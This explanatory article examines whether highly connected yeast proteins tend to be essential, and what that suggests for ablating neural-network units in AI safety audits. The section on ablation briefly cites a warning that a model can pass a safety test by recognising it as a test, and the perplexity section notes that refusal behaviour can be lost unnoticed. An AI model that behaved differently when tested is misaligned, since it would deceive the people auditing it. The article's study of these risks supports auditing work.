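# Hub proteins, critical units in neural networks, and what ablation can show in a safety audit

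## What are hubs, essential proteins and ablations?

Proteins do much of their work by binding to one another, and biologists draw these contacts as a network. In baker's yeast and some other organisms, the proteins with the most partners are more likely than others to be ones the cell cannot live without. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems, also consist of many connected parts, or units. This raises the question of whether the well-connected units also tend to be the ones an AI system cannot work without.

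Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001) reported in *Lethality and centrality in protein networks* that highly connected yeast proteins were about three times as likely to be indispensable as sparsely connected ones. Biologists call this pattern the centrality-lethality rule; a plainer name is the hub rule. Safety auditors can switch off parts of an AI model to find out what its behaviour depends on, but a large model has far more combinations of parts than anyone can test. If the hub rule also held in neural networks, counting connections would help auditors narrow the search.

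### Genes, proteins and deletion screens

A gene is a stretch of DNA that holds the instructions for building a protein. Proteins speed up chemical reactions, give the cell its structure and carry its signals. *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* (Baruch, Schuldiner and Klein, 2025) reports that baker's yeast has fewer than 6,000 protein-coding genes and that almost every one yields a single protein. Yeast is therefore convenient for experiments, because deleting one gene usually removes just one protein.

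Between 1998 and 2002, a consortium of laboratories deleted genes one at a time across the whole yeast genome. Giaever and Nislow (2014) describe the procedure in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*. For each gene, the laboratories made a piece of DNA that carried resistance to a drug and had ends matching the DNA on either side of the gene. Inside the cell, this piece replaced the gene, and a dose of the drug then killed the cells in which the replacement had failed. The consortium succeeded with 96.5% of the genes it attempted.

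Nobody knew in advance which genes a yeast cell needs, and a cell that loses an essential gene dies before anyone can study it. The consortium got around this by using the fact that yeast can live with either two sets of chromosomes or one. It first deleted one copy of a gene from cells with two sets, so that the other copy kept them alive. Then it made the cells form spores, each of which receives only one set. Half the spores inherit the working gene and half inherit the deletion. The gene is essential if the spores with the deletion never grow into colonies. By this test, 18.7% of 5,916 genes, or about 1,100, were essential in a rich medium containing glucose.

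An "essential" gene is one that is essential under the conditions and in the strain tested. A gene for making a nutrient, for example, may matter only when the growth medium lacks that nutrient. *Recent advances in the characterization of essential genes* therefore argues that researchers must define the environment precisely before calling a gene essential. *Genetic Background and Gene Essentiality* describes a retest of 175 genes in three wild strains of the nematode worm *C. elegans*. Earlier work had classed all 175 as nonessential, but 45 proved essential in at least one of the three strains.

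Classifying genes as simply essential or nonessential also hides a lot of variation. Of the yeast strains that survived losing a gene, 15% grew slowly even in rich medium, and Giaever and Nislow cite earlier work suggesting that essentiality is better thought of as a spectrum. Survival can also be misleading, because yeast that has lost a gene sometimes acquires a second mutation elsewhere that compensates for the loss.

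### How biologists detect interactions

Two methods supply most of the large maps of protein interactions.

According to *Yeast Two-Hybrid, a Powerful Tool for Systems Biology*, Fields and Song introduced the yeast two-hybrid test in 1989 to check whether two proteins bind directly to each other. The experimenter splits a gene-activating protein into two halves and fuses one half to each of the two proteins being tested. If those proteins bind, the halves come back together and switch on a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to detect.

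In affinity purification, an experimenter pulls one tagged protein, called the bait, out of broken-open cells along with whatever is attached to it. A mass spectrometer then identifies the proteins collected.

The first method finds direct contacts, and the second finds members of the same complex, a group of proteins that work while bound together. If eight proteins form a ring, each touches two neighbours, so a perfect set of two-hybrid tests would record eight interactions. A perfect set of affinity purifications would record all 28 possible pairs, and every protein would appear to have seven partners instead of two. Affinity purification also tends to produce false positives, partly because abundant proteins turn up in many purifications. Yu, Ivanic and colleagues (2009) set out to correct this problem in *A Novel Scoring Approach for Protein Co-Purification Data Reveals High Interaction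 Specificity*.

Maps of the protein interactions in a single species can differ greatly. The yeast map that Jeong and colleagues used, which came mostly from two-hybrid tests, had 1,870 proteins and 2,240 interactions. Each interaction involves two proteins, so the average protein had about 2.4 partners. *The social and structural architecture of the yeast protein interactome* (Michaelis, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used pull-downs of more than 4,000 tagged proteins and reported 31,004 interactions among 3,927 proteins, an average of about 16 partners. The increase is due partly to better coverage and partly to the method. Even studies that use the same general method can disagree. Two earlier large-scale pull-down surveys of yeast shared only 13% of their interactions.

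### Degree, hubs and betweenness

Mathematicians call a network of this kind a graph. Its points are nodes and the links between them are edges. In a protein interaction network, the nodes are proteins and the edges are detected physical interactions. The degree of a node is the number of edges it has or, if the edges are weighted (for instance, by link strength), the sum of their weights.

A hub is a node whose degree is among the highest in its graph, but the cutoff is a matter of choice. Vandereyken, Van Leene and colleagues (2018), in *Hub Protein Controversy*, found studies that set it at 5, 8, 10, 20 or 50 partners, and others that took the top 10% of proteins. A fixed number of partners works poorly as a cutoff across different maps. In the 2023 yeast map, the median protein has six partners, so a cutoff of "more than five" would classify at least half the map's proteins as hubs.

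A node's degree depends only on its immediate neighbours, while its betweenness depends on the whole graph. Betweenness measures how often the shortest path between two other nodes passes through the node, counted over every pair. A pair with several equally short paths contributes the fraction of them that pass through the node. Rodrigues (2019), in *Network centrality*, points out that a node of high degree can sit at the edge of a network and so not be central in this sense.

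The two measures can diverge even in a network of seven nodes. In one such network, A, B and C form a triangle, and a tail runs from C through D, E and F to G. For any one node, the other six form 15 pairs.

| Node | Neighbours | Degree | Pairs (of 15) whose shortest path runs through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | 2 | 0 |
| B | A, C | 2 | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 3 | 8 |
| D | C, E | 2 | 9 |
| E | D, F | 2 | 8 |
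| F | E, G | 2 | 5 |
| G | F | 1 | 0 |

C has the highest degree. It lies between A and B on one side and the four tail nodes on the other, so it connects 2 × 4 = 8 of the 15 pairs of other nodes, a betweenness of 8/15, or 0.53. D has only two edges, but it separates three nodes from three others, so it connects 3 × 3 = 9 pairs and has a betweenness of 0.60. Removing D would therefore disconnect the most pairs, although C ranks first by degree. In the yeast map, Michaelis and colleagues call proteins with high betweenness "bottlenecks".

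These definitions also apply outside biology. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the idea of degree to rank the neurons of five language models by how connected they are, then disables the most connected ones.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The dominant design is the transformer, which is used in assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how language models work internally, describes the transformer's arithmetic in a form that suits experiments on individual parts.

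The model first converts each token of the text into a long list of numbers, the hidden state. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, one after another. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It computes corrections and adds them:

new hidden state = old hidden state + output of the attention heads + output of the neurons

Attention heads move information from one place in the text to another. For each token, a head computes weights over that token and the ones before it, takes a weighted average of information from their hidden states, and adds the result to the current token's hidden state. In "Marie lost her keys because she", a head might carry information about "Marie" forward to "she". Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and their outputs add up.

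Neurons work on one token at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, which already includes what the heads have added, and passes the sum through a simple function. In the original transformer, this function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed pattern of numbers by the result and adds it to the hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

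Each head and neuron adds its output to the hidden state, so the hidden state at any depth equals the starting list plus all the outputs so far. An experimenter can therefore subtract one contribution from the sum. Later computations then receive a different hidden state and may produce different results. Removing a head, for example, changes the input to the neurons in its own layer and to every later layer. Heads and neurons are the obvious units to remove, but an experimenter can also remove a single coordinate of the hidden state, meaning one position in the list. Because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, researchers also work with features, which are patterns spread over many coordinates that correspond to one recognisable concept.

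The usual yardstick for how well a language model predicts text is perplexity. Take a passage of N tokens, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came i-th. Then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perfect predictor scores 1. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter scores 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options each time. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens scores 50,000, and a damaged model can score even higher if it puts nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) uses perplexity to measure the harm from silencing a handful of neurons. Because perplexity is an average over ordinary text, a model could lose one narrow behaviour, such as refusing dangerous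 requests, with hardly any change in its score.

### Ablation

In an ablation, researchers replace a unit's output with a fixed or uninformative value, such as zero, and measure what changes. This gives evidence about which internal parts a behaviour depends on. An auditor would want that evidence because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a model can pass a safety test by recognising that it is a test.

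Similar methods are used in biology. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists "knockout", the geneticists' word for a deleted gene, as another name for ablation. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, took the idea from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a small region of an animal's brain and observe what the animal can no longer do. They first tested a tiny network, much simpler than a transformer, with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, which recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They disabled single units by setting all their incoming weights to zero, then retested the network on 10,000 images.

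This is very nearly a deletion screen, except that it measures accuracy instead of growth, and the results were just as uneven. Removing one first-layer unit lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing another lowered it by 1.4. A unit whose removal causes a large loss is a critical unit, but calling a unit critical requires stating the measure, much as calling a protein essential requires stating the growth medium. Removing one unit in the same layer lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mainly because the network got worse at recognising the digit 1. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points.

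## How strongly does a protein's number of connections predict that it is essential?

The hub rule grew out of a prediction about networks in general. In *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, Jeong and colleagues first found that most proteins in their yeast map had only a few interaction partners, while a handful had many. The share of proteins with k partners roughly followed a power law, meaning that it was proportional to k raised to a fixed negative power. If the power is −3, for example, proteins with 20 partners are one-eighth as common as proteins with 10. Beyond about 20 partners, the share fell faster than a power law predicts.

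Earlier work had found that networks of this shape tolerate random damage but break up when they lose their most connected nodes. When Jeong and colleagues simulated both kinds of damage on the yeast map, removing random proteins left its overall structure intact, but removing the best-connected ones quickly lengthened the paths between the remaining proteins. They reasoned that if a cell depends on its network staying connected, deleting a hub should kill the cell more often than deleting a protein with few partners.

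A study of records from 1,572 yeast mutants, each missing a single protein, found that about 21% of proteins with five or fewer links were essential, compared with about 62% of those with more than 15 links.

### Most essential proteins are not hubs

Only about 11 of the 1,572 proteins with a known outcome (0.7%) had more than 15 links. The 62% figure therefore comes from roughly seven essential proteins among those 11.

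| Links | Proteins | Essential proteins | Share essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | about 1,460 | about 307 | 21% |
| 6 to 15 | about 100 | not reported | not reported |
| More than 15 | about 11 | about 7 | 62% |

These counts are approximate because the published percentages are rounded and the figure of 93% for proteins with five or fewer links may refer to the whole map rather than to the 1,572 mutants. Even so, essential proteins with five or fewer links outnumbered essential hubs by more than 40 to one.

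Two measures separate the rule's success from its failure here. Suppose a biologist predicts that every hub is essential and every other protein is not. Then

precision = essential hubs ÷ all hubs

recall = essential hubs ÷ all essential proteins

Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of essential proteins that are correctly predicted. For the yeast data, precision is about 7 ÷ 11, or a little over 60%. The middle row of the table could contain anywhere from zero to about 100 essential proteins, so the total is between about 314 and 414, and recall is about 2% across that range.

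Recall is this low partly because the cutoff is strict. A list of 11 proteins could include at most 4% of the essential ones. A looser cutoff catches more of them but lowers precision. Gustafson, Snitkin and colleagues (2006), in *Towards the identification of essential genes using targeted genome sequencing*, took the top 5% of yeast proteins by degree and found that 42% were essential, compared with about 17% expected by chance. In a group of 1,000 proteins, there would be 50 hubs and 170 essential proteins, and 21 of the hubs would be essential. Precision is 42% and recall is 21 ÷ 170, or about 12%. Picking 50 proteins at random would find eight or nine essential ones, so degree helps a good deal, but the list still misses 149 of the 170.

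Jeong and colleagues also reported a correlation of 0.75, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. To calculate it, they grouped proteins by their exact number of links and compared that number with the share of each group that was essential. The correlation therefore doesn't describe individual proteins. Grouping averages away the differences between proteins with the same number of links, which usually makes a correlation look stronger. Unless the groups are weighted by size, a group of one or two hubs also counts as much as a group of several hundred proteins.

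Ivanic, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of Protein Abundance on High-Throughput Protein-Protein Interaction Detection*, compared the degree of yeast proteins with their abundance, meaning how many copies of each protein a cell contains. The correlation across individual proteins was 0.29. Averaging the abundance of all proteins with the same degree raised it to 0.52 in the same data.

### Do the maps favour essential proteins?

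A more serious objection is that the maps might be biased. Coulomb and colleagues raised this about the Database of Interacting Proteins (DIP), which includes results from many small experiments. Gustafson and colleagues summarise the argument as follows: those experiments disproportionately involve essential proteins, which therefore accumulate more recorded partners. When Coulomb and colleagues used two-hybrid screens of the whole genome, in which nobody had picked out interesting proteins beforehand, the relationship between degree and essentiality disappeared. Gustafson and colleagues took their degrees from DIP, so the objection also applies to their 42%.

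Batada, Hurst and Tyers (2006), in *Evolutionary and Physiological Importance of Hub Proteins*, replied using a different dataset, 11,334 interactions gathered from 30 years of published yeast research. They considered these more reliable than the output of large screens because specialists had done the experiments and reviewers had checked them. The geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very large values, was about seven partners for essential proteins and about three for nonessential ones. The gap remained after they adjusted for protein abundance.

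They blamed the contrary result on the two-hybrid method, which misses many real interactions and so probably undercounts the partners of well-connected proteins. Among proteins that appeared only in two-hybrid tests, essential ones averaged 2.3 partners and nonessential ones 2.1. Among proteins that appeared only in affinity purifications, the averages were 7.9 and 3.7. But the two-hybrid group included only 42 essential proteins, too few to support a firm conclusion. Affinity purification can also mislead, because a protein may have many partners simply because it belongs to a large complex.

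Batada and colleagues also found that combining the two kinds of data can create a correlation that neither contains. Among nonessential proteins, yeast grew more slowly after losing a well-connected one, though in most of their comparisons degree accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in growth. The relationship vanished when they separated proteins known only from two-hybrid tests from those known only from affinity purification. The two-hybrid proteins had fewer partners and mattered less for growth than the affinity-purification proteins, so pooling the two groups produced a trend. In a stricter set of interactions, each with more than one piece of evidence, degree and growth did have a correlation of −0.24 among the affinity-purification proteins. Batada and colleagues concluded that the effect is real but easily lost in noisy data.

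The two sides were looking at largely different hubs. The correlation between a protein's number of partners in the literature collection and its number in the large-scale screens was only 0.37, and the top 10% of proteins in each overlapped by just 29%. Ssa1, a protein that helps many others fold correctly, had 44 partners in the literature collection and two in the screens.

Better two-hybrid data still showed no relationship between degree and essentiality. By 2008, biologists had three whole-genome two-hybrid maps of yeast that performed well in independent checks. Together they contained 2,930 interactions among 2,018 proteins, and degree was unrelated to essentiality in the combined map and in each separate map. The choice of proteins tested probably explains the original finding. Part of the early two-hybrid data came from a focused experiment on 193 proteins chosen as baits, which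 gave those proteins extra chances to find partners. Most of the hubs in that part of the data were baits, and about 35% of the baits were essential, compared with 18% of all yeast genes.

The combined two-hybrid map still covered only about a fifth of the direct interactions thought to exist in yeast, so missing data could be hiding a real relationship. Against that, degree in the same map did go with something else. Proteins with more partners affected a larger number of traits when yeast lost them, so the degrees were not pure noise. (That result, like the original 0.75, came from grouped proteins.)

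Wuchty and Uetz (2014), in *Protein-protein Interaction Networks of E. coli and S. cerevisiae are similar*, repeated the comparison in the bacterium *E. coli* and in baker's yeast (*S. cerevisiae*). For each species they used a two-hybrid map, a map of complexes from affinity purification, and a set of direct interactions from the literature. They counted the essential proteins among those with at least k partners and compared this count with the number expected if the "essential" label were assigned at random. In both species, the share of essential proteins rose with the number of partners in the affinity-purification and literature sets but not in the two-hybrid maps. The results depended more on the method than on the species, even though bacteria and yeast are only distantly related. *Essentiality and centrality in protein interaction networks revisited* likewise reports no clear trend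 in maps of direct interactions from *E. coli*, yeast and humans.

According to Wuchty and Uetz, most interactions in the literature sets also came from two-hybrid tests. The hub rule thus appeared when researchers chose which proteins to test and disappeared when they tested nearly all of them with much the same technique. This fits Coulomb's objection well but doesn't prove it, since a small, careful experiment may also miss fewer interactions than a large screen.

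### Abundance and research attention

Protein abundance could produce the hub rule even if hubs have no special role. Affinity purification tends to detect extra partners for abundant proteins, so if essential proteins are more abundant, they will have higher degrees in the data. Abundance would then be a confounder, making degree and essentiality appear more closely related than they are.

Both conditions hold in yeast. Ivanic and colleagues found correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 between degree and abundance in the affinity-purification data, and practically none in the two-hybrid data. They also found that essential proteins are generally more abundant than others. In a given dataset, degree usually correlated with both abundance and essentiality, or with neither. Keeping only high-confidence interactions did not remove the correlation between degree and abundance.

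Abundance can't be the whole explanation. In the literature collection that Batada and colleagues used, the correlation between abundance and degree was under 0.05, yet essential proteins still had more than twice as many partners as nonessential ones. But that collection is biased towards proteins that scientists already find interesting, as Batada and colleagues acknowledged. The two main types of data that support the hub rule each have a different weakness that could help to produce it.

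Researchers have tested some proteins, such as those related to cancer, far more than others, which can distort a map of protein interactions. Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*, combined 41,862 studies of human proteins into a single map of 17,865 proteins and 471,693 interactions. Proteins that researchers had used as bait more often tended to have more partners, with a correlation of 0.57.

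Blumenthal and colleagues then simulated an extreme case, in which no protein interacts with any other. The simulation had 16,777 proteins, and each time one served as bait, every other protein had a 1 in 1,700 chance of showing up as a false partner. A protein used once would therefore collect about 10 false partners (16,777 ÷ 1,700). A protein used 100 times would collect about 960, slightly less than 100 times as many because some false partners turn up more than once. They drew the number of times each protein served as bait from real records, in which a few proteins have been used many times and most only a few. Every link in the resulting map was false, but the map still had hubs and its degrees followed a power law.

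Real studies showed a similar effect. Among single-study networks with at least 200 interactions, those that did not fit a power law outnumbered those that did by about 3.5 to 1. But when Blumenthal and colleagues merged randomly chosen studies whose networks did not fit, more than half of the combined networks fit a power law. The share rose to 83% when they merged 300 studies at a time.

Blumenthal and colleagues studied the shape of the maps and did not test whether hubs are essential. Their simulation implies that a power law is poor evidence for hubs, not that real hubs don't exist. But the mechanism applies to the hub rule. If scientists test essential proteins more often than others, those proteins will gain links, including false ones, and a map that combines thousands of studies will show essential hubs whether or not the cell has them.

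### Results from other species

Most broad surveys nevertheless support the rule. In a comparison of 20 organisms, essential proteins had significantly higher average degree and betweenness than their networks as a whole. *Linkers of Cell Polarity and Cell Cycle Regulation* found that degree was the best network measure for predicting which gene deletions would be lethal in fission yeast, which is only distantly related to baker's yeast. Hubs, defined as the top 20% of proteins, were essential even more often than in baker's yeast. An early human analysis in *How complete are current yeast and human protein-interaction networks?* used about 31,000 interactions and also found that genes with more partners were more likely to be essential, though its list of essential genes came partly from experiments on mice and zebrafish.

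The comparison of 20 organisms and the fission yeast study both used networks from STRING, a database that combines laboratory results with computer predictions and automated searches of the scientific literature. A link in STRING can mean that two proteins work in the same process, even if they never touch. The database's wide coverage allows researchers to study many species, but a protein's number of links again depends partly on how much it has been studied, so the results from the 20 organisms are not independent confirmations.

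The result can also depend on what counts as a hub. *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast* counted how many complexes each protein belongs to, and found that proteins in many complexes, which usually have more partners too, were no more likely to be essential than proteins in one or a few. Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, examined several proposed reasons for the rule.

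*Explainable deep learning framework for cancer therapeutic target prioritization* (Alkhadrawi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures the relationship in human genes without grouping them. The study took 8,236 genes from STRING, keeping only high-confidence links, and compared each gene's degree with its score in DepMap, a project that disables genes across hundreds of cancer cell lines and measures the effect on the cells. A lower score means that the cells depend more on the gene.

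The Spearman correlation between degree and DepMap score, which compares the genes' ranks on the two measures, was −0.357. Low scores mark the most essential genes, so the negative correlation supports the hub rule. Squaring it gives about 0.13, so a gene's rank by degree accounts for about 13% of the variation in its rank by essentiality. Betweenness correlated more weakly with DepMap score, at −0.164. The correlations are the safest part of this work to rely on, because some of its counts are inconsistent. The genes that Alkhadrawi and colleagues classify as central and non-central total 8,532, which is more than the number in the network.

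### Why a good ranking can still give a poor shortlist

Someone looking for essential genes needs a list of candidates to test, and a correlation doesn't measure how good that list would be. *EssentialGIN* (Mansourirad, Narimani and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that come closer to measuring this. It introduces a neural network that predicts essential genes and compares it with simpler methods, including ranking genes by degree alone.

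One of their measures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen essential gene has a higher degree than a randomly chosen nonessential gene, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Another measure, AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the list grows long enough to include every essential gene. Its baseline is the share of genes that are essential, which is about what a random ranking would score.

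For human genes, ranking by degree gave these results in three databases:

| Database | Share of genes that are essential | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRING | 10% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| BioGRID | 11% | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| DIP | 22% | 0.60 | 0.29 |

The same ranking has an AUROC of 0.80 but an AUPR of only 0.31 because essential genes are rare. For example, if 100 of 1,000 genes are essential, a degree cutoff might select 60% of the essential genes and 15% of the others. These numbers are invented, but they fit an AUROC of about 0.8. The cutoff would select 60 essential genes and 135 nonessential ones (15% of 900), so recall would be 60% but precision only 31% (60 ÷ 195).

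If half of the 1,000 genes were essential, the same cutoff would select 300 essential genes and 75 others, and precision would be 80%. AUROC would not change, because it compares one essential gene with one nonessential gene and does not depend on how many of each there are. In the original example, a stricter cutoff might select 22 essential genes and 18 others, which would raise precision to 55% but lower recall to 22%.

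Mansourirad and colleagues describe the precision and recall of degree as poor and conclude that it does not distinguish essential genes from the rest. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because in STRING the AUPR is about three times the baseline. A biologist who can run only a limited number of experiments would do much better starting with the hubs than choosing genes at random. In DIP, the advantage is small. The database matters in other species too. For fruit flies, the AUROC of degree ranges from 0.56 in DIP to 0.78 in BioGRID.

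Properties simpler than degree also help predict whether a protein is essential. One is length, which can be measured without an interaction map. In yeast, Gustafson and colleagues found that about 26% of the longest tenth of proteins were essential, compared with about 17% expected by chance. The best single predictor they found was how many other species have a version of the same gene.

Which partners a protein has, and not only how many, helps predict whether it is essential. Mansourirad and colleagues' neural network reached an AUPR of 0.60 using only the human STRING network, nearly twice the score for degree. Adding gene activity data raised it to 0.69. However, a trained model can also pick up the effects of research attention, so some of the gain over degree may reflect how the proteins were studied rather than their biology.

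## Why are hub proteins essential more often?

Which partners a protein has matters as well as how many, and this is a clue to why hubs are essential more often. Biologists have offered three main explanations. One is that hubs hold the whole network together. Another is that a few interactions are vital, and a protein with many interactions is more likely to have one of them. The third is that hubs belong to large groups of proteins that the cell needs as complete working units. Each explanation relies on different facts about the cell, so each implies different conditions under which a similar rule would hold in a neural network.

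### Keeping the network connected

Jeong and colleagues took their explanation from research on networks in general. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, the links were random, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. In the other, new nodes were more likely to attach to nodes that already had many links, which produced a few large hubs.

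Removing a random 5% of nodes from the network with hubs did not change the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Most of its nodes have few links, so a random choice rarely hits an important one. Removing the best-connected 5% doubled that length. In the network without hubs, it made little difference whether Albert and colleagues removed nodes at random or removed the best-connected ones. A smaller pair of networks with 130 nodes each helps to explain the contrast. The five best-connected nodes reached more than 60% of the network with hubs, but only 27% of the other.

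*Lethality and centrality in protein networks* applied this reasoning to yeast, but its simulated deletions could not show that longer paths kill cells. Hubs might be important for connectivity and also essential, with neither fact causing the other.

If cells die because their network falls apart, then essential proteins should hold it together more than nonessential proteins with equally many partners. Zotenko and colleagues tested this prediction on six yeast maps, made from different kinds of evidence. They deleted every essential protein from a map and measured the share of proteins in the largest connected piece. For comparison, they deleted the same number of nonessential proteins, chosen at random but matched for number of partners.

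They also tested betweenness. In several of the maps, deleting proteins with high betweenness broke up the network more effectively than deleting hubs. So if connectivity were the reason for the hub rule, betweenness should predict essentiality better than degree does. They compared the two predictors using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation.

| Type of yeast map | Proteins | Largest piece after deleting essential proteins | Largest piece after deleting matched nonessential proteins | Correlation of betweenness with essentiality | Same correlation, controlling for degree |
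|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, filtered for reliability | 2,316 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 0.15 | −0.002 |
| Small experiments from the literature | 3,224 | 57.8% | 55.1% | 0.21 | 0.003 |
| Interactions reported at least twice | 2,752 | 52.1% | 52.5% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Affinity purification | 1,994 | 51.2% | 51.2% | 0.12 | 0.018 |
| Computer predictions | 4,135 | 68.5% | 62.5% | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Two-hybrid | 400 | 41.0% | 39.7% | 0.10 | 0.048 |

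Deleting the essential proteins did not do clearly more damage in any of the six maps. It did less damage in the map of predicted interactions, where a larger share of the proteins stayed connected. Betweenness correlated with essentiality, but only because proteins with high betweenness tend to have many partners. The correlation almost disappeared after controlling for degree. The largest remaining correlation, 0.048, came from the smallest map and could easily be due to chance.

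The affinity-purification map is especially hard to reconcile with the connectivity explanation. Its hubs were essential more often than its other proteins, yet deleting them broke up the network much less than deleting proteins with high betweenness did.

He and Zhang (2006), in *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?*, had already reached a similar conclusion from another yeast map. Essential proteins did not have higher betweenness than nonessential proteins with the same number of partners. Removing links between essential proteins also disconnected fewer pairs of proteins than removing other links.

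The hubs that do most to connect the yeast network are not the ones that yeast most often needs. Biologists call a hub a party hub if cells make it at the same times as its partners, and a date hub if they don't. Zotenko and colleagues discuss earlier work by Han and colleagues, in which removing date hubs broke up the network far more than removing party hubs, but party hubs were essential slightly more often. In 2013, *Simple Topological Features Reflect Dynamics and Modularity in Protein Interaction Networks* also reported that party hubs were more likely to be essential.

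*Essentiality and centrality in protein interaction networks revisited* later argued, using a different measure, that a protein's position in the network helps explain why it is essential. The measure was membership in a minimum dominating set, the smallest group of proteins such that every protein outside it interacts directly with at least one inside. In a yeast two-hybrid map of 2,640 proteins, this group had 569 members, and 179 of them were essential, more than expected by chance. Deleting these 179 split the map into more pieces than deleting an equal number of the best-connected essential proteins.

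This result doesn't resolve the problems with the connectivity explanation. Members of the group had 8.5 partners on average, compared with 3.9 for all proteins in the map, and the study did not compare them with proteins outside the group that had as many partners. It also measured damage to the map rather than to the cell.

The connectivity explanation would apply to a neural network only if the output depended on routes that pass through a few units and have no detours. A transformer's design makes this less likely, because when an experimenter silences one head or neuron, the hidden state still carries information between the others. A bottleneck could still exist if, for example, only one head moved a certain piece of information from an earlier word to a later one. But that head might have few strong connections, so betweenness would be a better measure than degree.

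### Taking part in an essential interaction

He and Zhang proposed that hubs are essential more often because they have more interactions, regardless of their position in the network. In their account, the cell cannot live without certain interactions, and both proteins in such an interaction are essential because deleting either one destroys it. For example, the yeast proteins Spt16 and Pob3 work as a pair when the cell copies its DNA, and genetic experiments showed that their contact is critical. If essential interactions are scattered at random, a protein with 20 partners has 20 chances of taking part in one.

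But an interaction between two essential proteins may not be essential itself, because each protein may be essential for some other reason. To identify essential interactions directly, biologists would have to disrupt them one at a time without otherwise harming the proteins, which is difficult across a whole genome. He and Zhang instead estimated the number of essential interactions statistically.

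He and Zhang's map had 4,126 proteins and 7,356 interactions, of which 807 joined two essential proteins. Some links of this kind will occur by chance, especially if essential proteins have many partners. To find out how many, they rewired the map at random while keeping every protein's degree the same. One way to do this is to repeatedly pick two links, A–B and C–D, and replace them with A–D and C–B. Their 10,000 rewired maps averaged 592.6 links between essential proteins, and none had more than 807.

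The real map therefore had about 214 more such links than expected. He and Zhang assumed that essential interactions accounted for the whole excess. Dividing 214 by 7,356 gives about 2.9%, their estimate of the share of all interactions that are essential.

A protein can also be essential for reasons unrelated to its interactions with other proteins, such as a role in binding DNA. Let a be the probability that an interaction is essential, and let b be the probability that a protein is essential for some other reason. A protein with k partners is nonessential only if it escapes both. The chance that none of its k interactions is essential is (1 − a)ᵏ, and the chance that it has no other reason to be essential is 1 − b. Multiplying the two gives the probability that it is nonessential, so the probability that it is essential is

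P(k) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − a)ᵏ

He and Zhang estimated a at 0.0292. They then placed essential interactions on the map at random and marked the proteins at both ends as essential. This did not produce enough essential proteins, so they marked others at random until the total reached the real figure of 836. From this they estimated b at 0.1264. For a protein with 10 partners, (1 − a)¹⁰ is about 0.744. Multiplying this by 1 − b, which is 0.8736, gives 0.650, so the protein has a 35% chance of being essential.

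| Partners (k) | Probability of being essential |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 52% |

Yeast had 1,952 proteins with no known interactions, which were not used in the estimates. The formula gives each a 12.6% chance of being essential, and 11.9% of them were. It also matched the observed shares for proteins with up to 10 partners. He and Zhang left out proteins with more than 10, about 5% of the total, because too few proteins had each number of partners. The value for 20 partners is therefore an extrapolation, and the model's fit is untested for hubs.

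The estimates also vary between maps. Two other yeast maps gave about 4% and 7% for a, and about 4% and 22% for b. He and Zhang attributed the differences to missing and false interactions. Even a close fit would be limited evidence for the mechanism, since other mechanisms could also make essentiality rise with degree.

Zotenko and colleagues found a prediction that could distinguish this mechanism from others. Suppose proteins X and Y both bind to A, B and C but not to each other. In He and Zhang's model, each link has an independent chance of being essential. X and Y share no link, so knowing that X is essential should not help predict whether Y is.

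The researchers counted pairs of this kind with at least three shared partners and checked whether the two proteins were alike, meaning both essential or both nonessential. In the filtered database map, 1,135 of 1,849 pairs were alike (61%), while the model predicted 945 (51%). In the map of small experiments, 57% were alike, while the model predicted 53%. The two-hybrid map had so few links that the researchers required only one shared partner, but it also had more alike pairs than the model predicted. In most of these comparisons, the differences were far too large to be chance, and they remained when the researchers estimated a and b in other ways.

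The test was fair. Zotenko and colleagues left out the two maps whose links represent membership in the same complex, because He and Zhang had warned that their model might fail on maps of that kind. Zotenko and colleagues rejected the assumption that essential interactions are scattered evenly across the network, but not the existence of such interactions. The model needs that assumption to explain the hub rule.

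The estimate of 2.9% is probably too high as well. *Why do essential proteins tend to be clustered in the yeast interactome* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2010) attributes 67% to 75% of the excess links between essential proteins to links within complexes whose members have the same effect when deleted. If that share applied to He and Zhang's map, only about 54 to 71 of the 214 extra links would need another explanation, and the estimate would fall to between 0.7% and 1%. In 2026, *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network* still cited participation in important interactions as a possible reason why hubs are more often essential.

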